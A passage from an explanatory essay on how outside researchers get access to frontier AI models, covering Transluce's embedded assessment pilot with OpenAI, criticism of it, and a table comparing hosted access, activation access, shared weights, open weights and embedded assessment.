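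Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models and will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about internal-only models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see the gaps in its access.

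NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI broke its promise, but is glad that it chose credible organisations without being forced to. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

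### What a university group can get

Embedded assessors mostly check a company's claims about safety, which is closer to auditing than to open-ended research. Each works under an agreement with the company it examines. Transluce says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency, and it supports wider access for other researchers.

A university group without such an agreement can use hosted products on the same terms as any other customer. It may also qualify for some restricted models. Google's programme for cyber defenders permits academic research, and Anthropic accepts applications from organisations doing biomedical work. A group studying why models memorise some sentences and not others fits neither description. Even a group that qualified would normally receive only the model's answers, so it could not examine the model's internals.

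The table compares the main arrangements. In it, "access to internal activations" means access while the weights stay on the developer's computers, an option Liang and colleagues suggested in 2022.

| Arrangement | Studies it permits | Who misses out | Can others repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Tests of a model's answers, its safeguards and its effects on people | People whom the developer refuses or suspends | Only while the developer keeps that version available |
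| Access to internal activations | The above, and research into which parts of the model do what | Everyone the developer does not select | Only if the developer keeps that version and admits a second team |
| Weights under agreement | The above, and experiments that alter or fine-tune the model | People without a recognised institution or enough hardware | Other approved groups can, if they may keep the file |
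| Open weights | The same studies, without anyone's approval | Groups without enough hardware | Anyone who can run the file |
| Embedded assessment | Studies of training runs, internal tests and unreleased models | All but a few chosen organisations | Mostly not, because the evidence is confidential |

These arrangements allow different kinds of research, so they can't be ranked simply from less access to more. OpenAI's assessors can see training data and checkpoints, which most open-weight releases leave out. But they can't publish every step of an experiment, as a student with an open model can. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, commenting on METR's work at Anthropic, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

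Sharing weights under an agreement allows nearly every study that open release does, but the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did. A developer can reduce that risk by sharing them with fewer groups, but then fewer people can repeat the work.

Open weights also exclude people who cannot afford the hardware to use them. According to Solaiman and colleagues, fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which would fill 41 chips costing about $1 million in total. Groups can rent the hardware or use cheaper fine-tuning methods, and small models run on an ordinary computer. But a university that cannot afford to run the largest models might learn more from supervised access to the developer's machines than from having the weights.

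That makes access to internal activations the most promising substitute for open weights at the frontier. The weights would stay private, and the developer would supply the computing power and could watch for misuse. Goodfire's agreement suggests that companies can arrange this when they want to. For this access to serve science, the developer would also have to keep the version that researchers studied and let a second team check the first team's results. Someone other than the developer should choose that second team, for the same reason that Longpre and colleagues want universities or nonprofits to vet testers.

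Most research does not depend on how large models are released, because researchers mostly use small models that few people want to withhold. A system of approved access would have to cover questions about the strongest models, such as why an ability appears in them and not in smaller ones. Even a fair and generous approver would sometimes reject a good idea because it looked pointless, whereas a researcher with an open model could try it anyway.
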